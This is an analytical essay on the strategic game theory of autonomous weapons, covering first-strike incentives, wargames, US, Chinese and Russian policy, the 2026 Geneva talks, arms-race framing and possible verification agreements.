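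### Attacking before the lead runs out

A state can switch its weapons on and still wait for the other side to shoot. Whether attacking is the better choice depends partly on how long its lead will last.

Suppose one state has already delegated, and its lead is worth 20 if it fights now. War costs it 50, whoever starts it. Attacking today yields −30, so the state would much rather have peace. But it thinks war will come anyway with probability *w*. If the lead is permanent, waiting yields −30*w*, which is never worse than attacking. If the lead will be gone before the war starts, waiting yields −50*w*, which is worse than attacking once *w* exceeds 60%. For a lead worth 40, that threshold falls to 20%.

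The slower side benefits from delay because it needs time to copy the software or put out decoys, so it has good reason to negotiate and make promises. The faster side knows this and may dismiss even a sincere offer of talks as stalling.

This reasoning applies only if a government thinks its lead is large and will end soon, and that war is likely. The United States knew after 1945 that its atomic monopoly was temporary, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. War would have been enormously destructive, and it was far from certain to happen if the United States did not attack. The CIA's estimate that the monopoly would probably last until 1953 may also have helped prevent an attack, since a government that overestimates how long its lead will last feels less need to hurry.

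### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two states can also go to war when neither hopes to gain from it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

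In the weapons model, a small rise in *q* can lead both sides to delegate. Suppose two governments are each 80% confident that the other will hold back. At a *q* of 0.10, each needs 75% confidence to hold back itself, so neither delegates. Then an incident at sea raises *q* to 0.11. Each now needs about 83% confidence, so both delegate, although neither has changed its mind about the other's intentions. If either notices that the other has delegated, it will probably think war even more likely.

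*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites Schelling's view that two rivals are stable only if each could still retaliate after the other attacked first. By that test, delegating targeting decisions to machines makes a crisis more dangerous mainly between fleets that can disable each other in one salvo, where a few seconds can determine whether the victim can fire back. The paper adds that faster automated reactions may benefit a state that adopts them alone, by giving its leaders more time, but may do harm when both sides adopt them.

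Delegation is also harder to see than older preparations for war. In 1914, a government that called up its reserves had to move millions of men by train, which took days and was visible to its neighbours. Switching a weapon to automatic may leave no outward sign. A rival that sees no change has nothing to react to, but it also has no evidence that humans still control the weapon. It will probably assume they do in a calm year, but not during a crisis.

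History gives some reason to doubt that such fears often cause wars. Dan Reiter, a political scientist, found only three wars since 1816 that a state started or joined mainly because it expected an imminent attack: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. His 1995 article, which Horowitz and colleagues cite, is subtitled *Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*. Governments dislike being blamed for starting a war, and faster weapons do not reduce that blame. But leaders in most of those crises had days to think. Reiter also counted only wars, so his total leaves out confrontations in which frightened governments readied their weapons but did not fight.

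### Are swarms a reason to strike first?

Altmann and Sauer argue that autonomous weapons reduce stability in both peacetime and crises. They distinguish arms-race instability, in which each side's purchases provoke the other's, from crisis instability, in which the weapons themselves give both sides a reason to attack quickly. They link the two with a Cold War example, the missile with several warheads, which came out of the arms race and made striking first far more valuable. Suppose each side has 100 missiles, and destroying one on the ground takes two warheads. With one warhead per missile, a side that fires everything destroys only half of the enemy's missiles. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all of them by firing 20 missiles.

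They expect autonomous swarms to have a similar effect. An attacker risks none of its own soldiers, the drones can be cheap enough to throw away, and a defender struggles to stop many small weapons coming from all directions. They conclude that this gives "a strong incentive to seize the advantage of being the first on the offensive". If they are right about this, and right that no technical edge in autonomy lasts long, the leading state has a strong offensive weapon and limited time to use it.

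Much of this, however, depends on the drones rather than on who decides to fire. Remotely piloted drones also keep their operators out of danger, and they can be cheap. In June 2025 Ukraine launched more than 100 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases and hit bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. Pilots steered the drones remotely with some help from software. The attack succeeded because of surprise and long preparation. Delegating the decision to fire to software would matter more if an attack were too large for pilots to handle or if the defender jammed the radio links.

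Altmann and Sauer worry that swarms will force commanders to use their weapons or lose them, as does Johnson in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*. That risk depends on how easily an enemy can destroy the swarm before it launches. A commander with a thousand drones on one ship has reason to launch early because the ship is a tempting target, but could wait if the same drones were scattered across 200 vans. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that small drones have short ranges and carry little explosive. The short range means an attacker must first bring them close to the target, which may give a watchful defender some warning.

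They also fear that two swarms close together might react to a false sign of attack, such as a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame. In the model, this danger is part of *x*, the extra loss when both sides delegate. With the crisis numbers, *x* would have to rise from 2 to more than 69 before a state preferred to hold back while its rival delegated. Even then, the risk of accidents wouldn't guarantee restraint, because the game would be chicken, with each side hoping to delegate first and make the other back down.

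The argument applies only to confrontations in which both sides have machine-speed weapons. If only one side has them, its weapons have no opposing swarm to react to, though its government may find it easier to start a war that puts few of its own soldiers at risk.

### Could fear of a fast defeat lead to nuclear war?

A nuclear-armed state that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may fear that it will be unable to use its nuclear weapons by the time its leaders understand what is happening. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this fear could make the state escalate sooner. It might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, automate more of the launch process, plan to strike first, or authorise commanders in the field to launch without further orders. Authorising commanders leaves the decision to people, but to a larger number who are further from the capital and probably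 know less about the wider situation.

They thought a state would be most tempted if it doubted its second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. They were sceptical that AI would take this ability away, even though many analysts expect AI to help find submarines. An attacker has to detect a submarine, confirm what it is, follow it and bring a weapon within range, which can take hours or days. To disarm its enemy, it must do this for the whole fleet at nearly the same time. If it had a 90% chance of sinking each of ten submarines, it would have only a 35% chance of sinking them all, and one survivor could destroy several cities. But leaders might still take dangerous steps if they wrongly believed that their submarines were exposed.

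Faster software could also give leaders more time to decide what to do. If it sorts satellite and radar data sooner, they learn sooner whether an attack is under way. A state can have this benefit without delegating targeting decisions to software.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) returned to the question after two years as a Pentagon official. He still thinks that fear of losing quickly could push states to give commanders launch authority in advance, or to adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed. He argues that AI differs from other fast technologies, such as hypersonic missiles, because people may also trust it too much and hand over their judgement to it. Speed adds to this danger because people in a hurry rely on snap judgements.

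He devotes more of the article to reasons for expecting restraint than he did in 2019. Leaders like to keep control over escalation and avoid committing themselves in advance. Generals want weapons that work, and they know that an algorithm trained on simulated nuclear attacks has not been tested in a real one. Nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so planners would not be wholly unprepared for a fast one. He quotes the American general who ran the bomber force in 2016 and wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 because "I like the man in the loop". His main exception is Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo.

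The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows how a government can act on both its fear of losing its leadership and its wish to keep control. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Even in this extreme case, people would still have made the decision. Historians disagree about whether the system was ever fully in service. It may also have had a calming effect, because leaders who know that retaliation will follow their deaths can wait and check whether a warning is false.

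Horowitz concludes that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to use AI in ways that let a war escalate at machine speed. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan may be more tempted to use AI this way than the United States. Autocratic rulers who distrust their own officers might also accept more risk. He acknowledges that no good evidence yet exists to test any of this, because states have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems.

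The argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons but not for conventional forces. Secure nuclear-armed submarines do little to reassure an admiral who fears losing six destroyers in the first minute, because no sensible government would respond to that loss by destroying cities. Two states could both feel safe from nuclear attack and still be under heavy pressure to switch their ships and drones to automatic targeting.

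Another argument in the 2026 article makes a brief lead look more dangerous. Horowitz expects people to overrate a new military technology at first, distrust it after accidents, and only later judge it about right. A state is ahead of its rivals mostly while a technology is new. If it acts in a crisis before its lead disappears, it will be using weapons it understands poorly and may trust too much.

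### What happened in RAND's wargame?

Since no two armed forces with delegated weapons have yet faced each other in a crisis, researchers use wargames. The best-known is in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Wong described its setting in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power, and all four have AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers wanted to know whether machine-speed decisions would make a conflict escalate at machine speed too.

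The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, published an account of the moves in December 2020. After China announced that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyber attack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the AI that advised its commanders. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held a large naval exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched.

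China next followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States began hunting the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. "It was a different game after that", Wong recalled. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which took some damage and withdrew. China declared victory, and the American players said they would have considered attacking its carriers if the game had gone on.

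RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the foundation's account, however, the turning points are a blockade that nobody understood, attacks on uncrewed craft that seemed minor because nobody died, and then the loss of a crew. None of these obviously depended on decisions made in seconds. The players also delegated openly during the crisis by setting the ships' defences to automatic, and this provoked no response. Defensive weapons far from their targets may have looked less threatening than a swarm would have.

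RAND also found that players changed their weapons' level of autonomy to show resolve. Such a signal is risky because a rival may read it as preparation for an attack. The rival also has to notice it, so the sender would need to announce the change or otherwise make it visible.

According to the foundation, RAND judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting. The American and Japanese side mostly followed this arrangement, while China relied on AI for decisions but had people aboard its submarine. Because the sides differed in both respects, we can't tell from the game which difference mattered. The more cautious arrangement also had a drawback, since it left China to decide when to escalate.

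RAND calls the report exploratory, and a single game can't support firmer conclusions. War on the Rocks has published a list of common problems with wargames. Organisers usually run only a few games, players' backgrounds shape their choices in ways that are hard to measure, and people who have come to play a game are more inclined to act than real governments are. The last bias matters here because restraint depends on players choosing to do nothing. With different players, the same scenario might well have ended at the failed blockade.

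### Experiments with more than one game

Some researchers have since run crisis games as controlled experiments. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is based on simulations from early 2023 whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI. This closely resembles Schelling's problem, in which each side has to guess what the other is ready to do.

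*Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts into a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their choices with those of language models. Players faced the switching-on decision itself, choosing whether a new AI weapon should fire automatically or only help with targeting. The researchers varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. In the weapons model, accuracy acts through *c*, the cost of errors, while a short lead in a crisis acts through *q*.

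*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) included both remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in fights between company-sized units. Games like these can help show who wins a battle, but they begin after the shooting has started, so they provide little evidence about who would start it. A more recent crisis game took place at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. A participant's account, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes an AI-enabled defensive system driving the confrontation. It is one person's account of one game, so it has the same weaknesses as RAND's.

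The GovAI talk *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* treats greater speed and reduced human control as separate features of autonomous weapons. An experiment could vary them separately, for example by giving some players weapons that act quickly once a person approves and others weapons that act just as quickly without approval. To test the effect of a short lead, the organisers could tell half the players that their advantage will end in a month and the other half that it will last ten years, then count how many in each group attack.

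Such an experiment would need many games. If 30% of players with a lasting lead attack and 50% of those with a short-lived one do, researchers would need about 90 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is feasible with one-hour online games for single players. It would be very hard with teams of senior officials playing for several days, although their choices would tell us more about a real crisis.

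## Which game do governments think they are playing?

Governments act on the payoffs they believe in, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the earlier model, a leader gains 20 by using its lead and the laggard loses 80. Errors lower a delegating state's payoff by 3, and mutual delegation lowers each side's by another 2. If the chance that a leader uses its lead, *q*, is really 0.05, each state does best to hold back whatever its rival does. But if both governments think *q* is 0.2, they see a prisoner's dilemma. Both delegate, and each ends up with −5 instead of 0.

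Sometimes one mistaken government is enough to cause this. If *q* is really 0.05, a well-informed rival would still hold back, because it would lose 4 by holding back alone and 5 if both sides delegated. If *q* is really 0.1, it would lose 8 by holding back alone, so it would delegate too, even though it knows the other side has overrated the lead.

A government that overestimates the advantage of delegating first is unlikely to discover its mistake in peacetime, because it never finds out what the lead would have been worth in a war. It may feel vindicated when its rival follows. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites his research with Lauren Kahn, which found that people who know only a little about AI tend to be overconfident in it. Militaries also undervalue new weapons, as when Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar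 muzzle-loading guns to repeating rifles that already worked well.

Confident claims about speed are common. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) writes that differences in the ability to decide, and in its speed, "will prove to be decisive", but she cites no battle or trial in support. Eighteen days later the United States attacked Iran. It planned much faster than Iran did, but after nine months it was still fighting. Annett still wants people involved, with their role shifting between approving actions and supervising them depending on the pace of the fight and the risk of escalation.

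### What Washington says and does

The United States has never promised to keep a human decision in every engagement. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), allows autonomous weapons as long as commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the 2012 original makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. A ship's captain who switches on an automatic mode for one patch of sea could reasonably claim to have met the standard.

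On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), accuses US rivals of using AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage".

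The first belief would be enough to make the United States delegate in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both a state does better by delegating if its rival has done so. The evidence for this belief is mixed, at least for China, whose officers disagree in print about how far to trust machines. The second belief is harder to connect to delegation. The memorandum covers AI in intelligence work and planning as well as weapons, so the administration could gain the lasting advantage it seeks and still have a person make every decision to fire.

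Rivals will read the memorandum too. Less than three weeks after Trump signed it, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) accurately told readers in China and abroad that the memorandum instructs the American military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum also promises rigorous oversight, but a cautious planner in Beijing would probably give more weight to the faster adoption.

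Some members of Congress worry that the Pentagon will rush. Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks if the new directive shortened testing or left commanders less able to use their own judgement.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would have to record how they select targets and let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses, and it could not let AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The draft also gives an important role to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. But in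 the same draft the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The Pentagon has also resisted limits on how it can use AI. In February and March 2026 it took coercive measures against Anthropic, which makes the language model in the Pentagon's targeting software. According to the Arms Control Association, the company had refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon may have objected mainly to a supplier setting the limits, so the dispute does not prove that it wanted to build such weapons with Anthropic's models.

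Hegseth is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should reach its first working capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission statement lists building cheap unmanned weapons in quantity, adapting them quickly and "winning the cost exchange", but not deciding faster than the enemy. A state could want all of this even if it were certain that its rivals would never let a machine decide to fire.

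### The Dutch minister's prisoner's dilemma

In February 2026 governments met in La Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The organisers asked them to sign a non-binding commitment to human oversight, risk assessments, robust testing and openness about how they use AI in conflict. Fewer than half of the countries present signed, and the United States and China declined, according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026).

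Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". As The Conversation explains it, they want responsible limits on military AI but fear that a less scrupulous enemy will exploit those limits. That fear is just as typical of an assurance game. The minister's phrase does not show what a state would do if it were certain that its enemy would also hold back. If the Netherlands would then prefer to keep its own limits, it is in an assurance game, and calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma makes it sound harder to resolve than it is.

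Fear of exploitation alone doesn't seem to explain the refusals. Nobody enforces a non-binding commitment, so a government that planned to cheat could have signed it and cheated. The United States had signed commitments at earlier REAIM summits. AI had improved by 2026, so the US view of the stakes may have changed, but the change of administration is a simpler explanation. In late 2025, the United States had joined Russia in opposing two United Nations resolutions that called for more scrutiny of military AI.

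### China and Russia

China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defines these weapons narrowly. In papers for the Geneva talks, Chinese diplomats described an unacceptable weapon as one that runs without any human control for its whole mission, can't be switched off, kills indiscriminately and changes its own behaviour beyond what people expect. Hardly any general would want such a weapon. China could sign the ban and still use drones that pick their own targets, as long as they had an off switch.

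Americans have not settled the definition of an autonomous weapon either. Tan (2026) argues for an update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, while CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would count the targeting software as a weapon, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. Under that broader definition, an agreement could cover a planning system such as Maven even if a person approved every strike. Governments are wary of definitions because accepting one may limit weapons they already own.

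Russia argues that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It is also the only one of the three fighting an enemy with comparable drones, under heavy jamming. The jamming gives it an immediate reason to want weapons that work without a radio link, and that reason has little to do with deciding faster than NATO.

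### Geneva, November 2026

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva for a five-day review conference in November 2026. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

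*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put alternatives beside all the important words. During Friday night, supporters accepted "an instrument", which might not be binding, instead of a binding "protocol". At about two in the morning, the text still referred to states negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three. Delegates said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

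The compromise kept only a mandate for a group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it should be binding only after the experts finish drafting it. The United States had argued for voluntary norms instead of treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, a legal news service. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it, and Løvold thinks that states serious about rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere.

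Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Many of those states have few advanced weapons to give up and would gain if the great powers accepted limits, so their support is weak evidence of what the United States, China or Russia would do.

A treaty without the great powers could still help rivals who both joined it, but it would offer much less to countries whose main rival stayed outside. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Russia had never joined.

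### Why would a state refuse?

A state that refuses binding rules might be playing any of the five games. For each game, the table lists a plausible motive for refusing and what the state might do next if it had that motive.

| Game | Why the state refuses | What would suggest this motive |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | It prefers that both sides delegate | It rejects even a treaty with reliable inspection |
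| Prisoner's dilemma | It wants mutual restraint but expects cheating | It asks for inspection and penalties |
| Assurance game | It doubts that its rival wants restraint | It offers to hold back in return for evidence |
| Chicken | It hopes its rival will hold back alone | It makes its own delegation hard to reverse |
| Harmony | It would hold back anyway and dislikes new rules | It keeps people in the decision without a treaty |

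Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" slightly suggests that it thinks it is playing deadlock or chicken. Negotiations were the obvious place to demand inspection or evidence, and Russia could have vetoed any result it disliked. But a delegation without instructions would have behaved the same way, and so would a government that generally dislikes new limits during a war.

The American position is even harder to place. The United States prefers voluntary norms, which would make sense if it believed the game was harmony, because it would then see no need for a treaty. The preference would also make sense in deadlock, where voluntary norms provide diplomatic cover. The American accusation that rivals ignore human oversight seems to fit an assurance game without trust better. Officials may well disagree with each other, so there may be no single American view.

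Votes on broad texts in Geneva rarely let observers rule out deadlock, but a conditional offer could. A government could say that it would keep a human decision in attacks on crewed ships for as long as a named rival did the same, and explain what evidence it would accept. Observers could then rule out deadlock for those attacks, unless they thought the offer was a bluff.

### Is it an arms race?

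Journalists and officials more often speak of an "AI arms race". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thinks the phrase is wrong. Under the definition he takes from Michael Wallace, who studied arms races in the 1970s, two or more states are in an arms race only if their rivalry makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race is above 10% and sometimes as high as 25%.

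Military AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government estimated that the American defence budget for 2020 included about $5 billion for AI research, roughly 0.7% of the total. Even doubling that in one year would have added less than 1% to the budget. Paul Scharre points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that its largest gains may be civilian.

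He prefers the term "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. In 2025 he used the term "adoption competition", which fits his view that militaries gain more by learning to use a technology well than by having it first.

The best reply is that budgets are a poor measure of this contest. Switching on an automatic mode costs almost nothing, so two militaries could race to remove people from targeting with hardly any spending. The 2020 figure is also old, and the Pentagon is now giving drones a command of their own. Scharre himself concedes that states could fall into an "arms race in speed". He borrows the idea from biology, where predators and prey can both evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other. He thinks such a contest could leave every state worse off, with less control over its wars, which is most of what people who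 warn of a race fear.

Scharre also fears that talk of a race will lead militaries to cut corners on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule because of a funding deadline, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Militaries can therefore cut corners without a foreign rival, though a rival gives them one more reason to do so.

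The word "race" matters mainly because it may encourage a government to assume that being first is most important, and so to overrate *q*. Spending figures cannot show which game two states are in. The states could be in a prisoner's dilemma over a cheap software update, or they could be spending heavily on drones in a deadlock that neither wants to leave.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave when they think they are in a race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. About 44% were from South Africa and 11% from Poland. Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. The Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons, paid for part of the work.

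In every round, each player chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which also paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize. A winner's risk of losing everything rose with the share of unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

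The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the difference was only 0.03 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. People in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, played unsafe more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. A separate measure of how much each person liked risk did not predict their choices either.

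The rival's last move predicted much more. A player's odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so, enough to raise an even chance to roughly 70%. This result came from exploratory analysis after the main predictions had failed. The association was also weaker in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. In that analysis, among players who had just played safe themselves, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe move, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

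The evidence for the title's claim is weaker still. When both players had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of playing unsafe by about 34%. This effect barely passed that threshold, and it did not pass when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. After the other combinations of moves, the estimated effect was near zero or in the opposite direction. The experiment therefore gives fair support to the idea that people copy a rival's risky move, but only weak support to the idea that falling behind makes them reckless.

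Governments face very different conditions from the players in this experiment. The players saw everything their rival did in the previous round, whereas a government may not know for years whether its rival has delegated. Players risked only their own earnings, but a weapon that fires by mistake can kill other people or start a war. Ministers also have staff and allies, and far more at stake than a small online payment. If governments copy each other, as these players may have done, they will often have to copy what they suspect rather than what they have seen, so false alarms would matter more than they did in the experiment.

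### Which limits suit which game?

In an assurance game, each state needs evidence that the other is holding back. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to keep encounters between their warships from escalating. The new agreement would give governments a forum for sharing information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. The United States and China could build it on their existing talks about incidents at sea. About sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military AI, but it sets out general principles and doesn't let states see what their rivals do in practice.

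Suppose a state needs to be 75% confident that its rival will hold back, but is only 70% confident. A few years of regular meetings could raise its confidence enough. But an agreement that stops accidents from escalating also makes mutual delegation less dangerous. In the model, if the agreement removed the extra loss of 2 that each side suffers when both delegate, the required confidence would rise from 75% to 83%. The two states would lose less if restraint failed, but restraint would be harder to achieve. This drawback doesn't apply to states in a deadlock, which will delegate anyway.

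Rivals also have to decide what to share. A navy that hands over its targeting software lets the other side practise against it. Records of particular incidents are safer to share. If American weapons had to log how they select targets, as the Senate committee proposes, the navy could show a rival the log after a mistaken shot. The rival would have to trust that nobody had altered the log, and the navy might not want to reveal what its sensors had detected.

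Reassurance is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma. At a *q* of 0.2, a state in the model gains 1 by delegating while its rival holds back. A penalty of slightly more than 1 would remove that gain and turn the game into an assurance game. The penalty would have to exceed 11 to make holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. Either penalty would have to be applied reliably, which requires somebody to notice the delegation.

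A body that works by consensus is unlikely to punish a member, since the offender can veto the decision. Individual states could threaten to stop selling the offender arms or computer chips, or to stop sharing intelligence with it. Such threats might deter a middle-sized country that depends on its suppliers, but they would do less to deter the United States or China. A credible ability to respond may work better between great powers. If both keep a tested automatic mode in reserve, and this cuts *q* from 0.2 to 0.1, they are back in an assurance game. The reserve can deter only if each side lets the other know it exists.

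In a game of chicken, a side wins by making its choice irreversible, so the useful rule keeps choices reversible. The American directive already calls for operators to be able to terminate an engagement. If rivals adopted the same rule and tested it in front of each other, neither could credibly claim that its drones could not be recalled.

Whichever game states think they are playing, they can most easily accept limits where speed helps least, as in strikes on fixed targets. They could agree to keep a person in every decision to attack a building and lose little military value. They could probably do the same for weapons that attack people on foot, the kind Stop Killer Robots most wants to ban, because soldiers can offset much of the machine's speed by scattering.

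The one relevant promise that the American and Chinese leaders have made each other fits this pattern. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A country with secure submarines gains little by launching a few seconds sooner, and a mistake could be disastrous. That makes the promise easy to keep, so it is poor evidence that the same governments would accept limits on weapons for which a few seconds matter.

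Missile defence is the opposite case. A treaty that banned automatic defences would require navies to give up the delegation they value most, and their governments would either refuse to sign or cheat. The Pentagon's directive requires a special senior review for autonomous weapons but makes an exception for supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks.

The exemption for missile defences has to be narrow, because systems that stop missiles can often shoot down aircraft too, as Patriot batteries did by mistake in 2003. A treaty could limit it to weapons that protect a particular ship or base, fire only at incoming munitions and have a person on watch who can switch them off. Outsiders could check some of this by watching a ship in exercises, but they could not easily tell whether its software would also allow it to fire at crewed aircraft.
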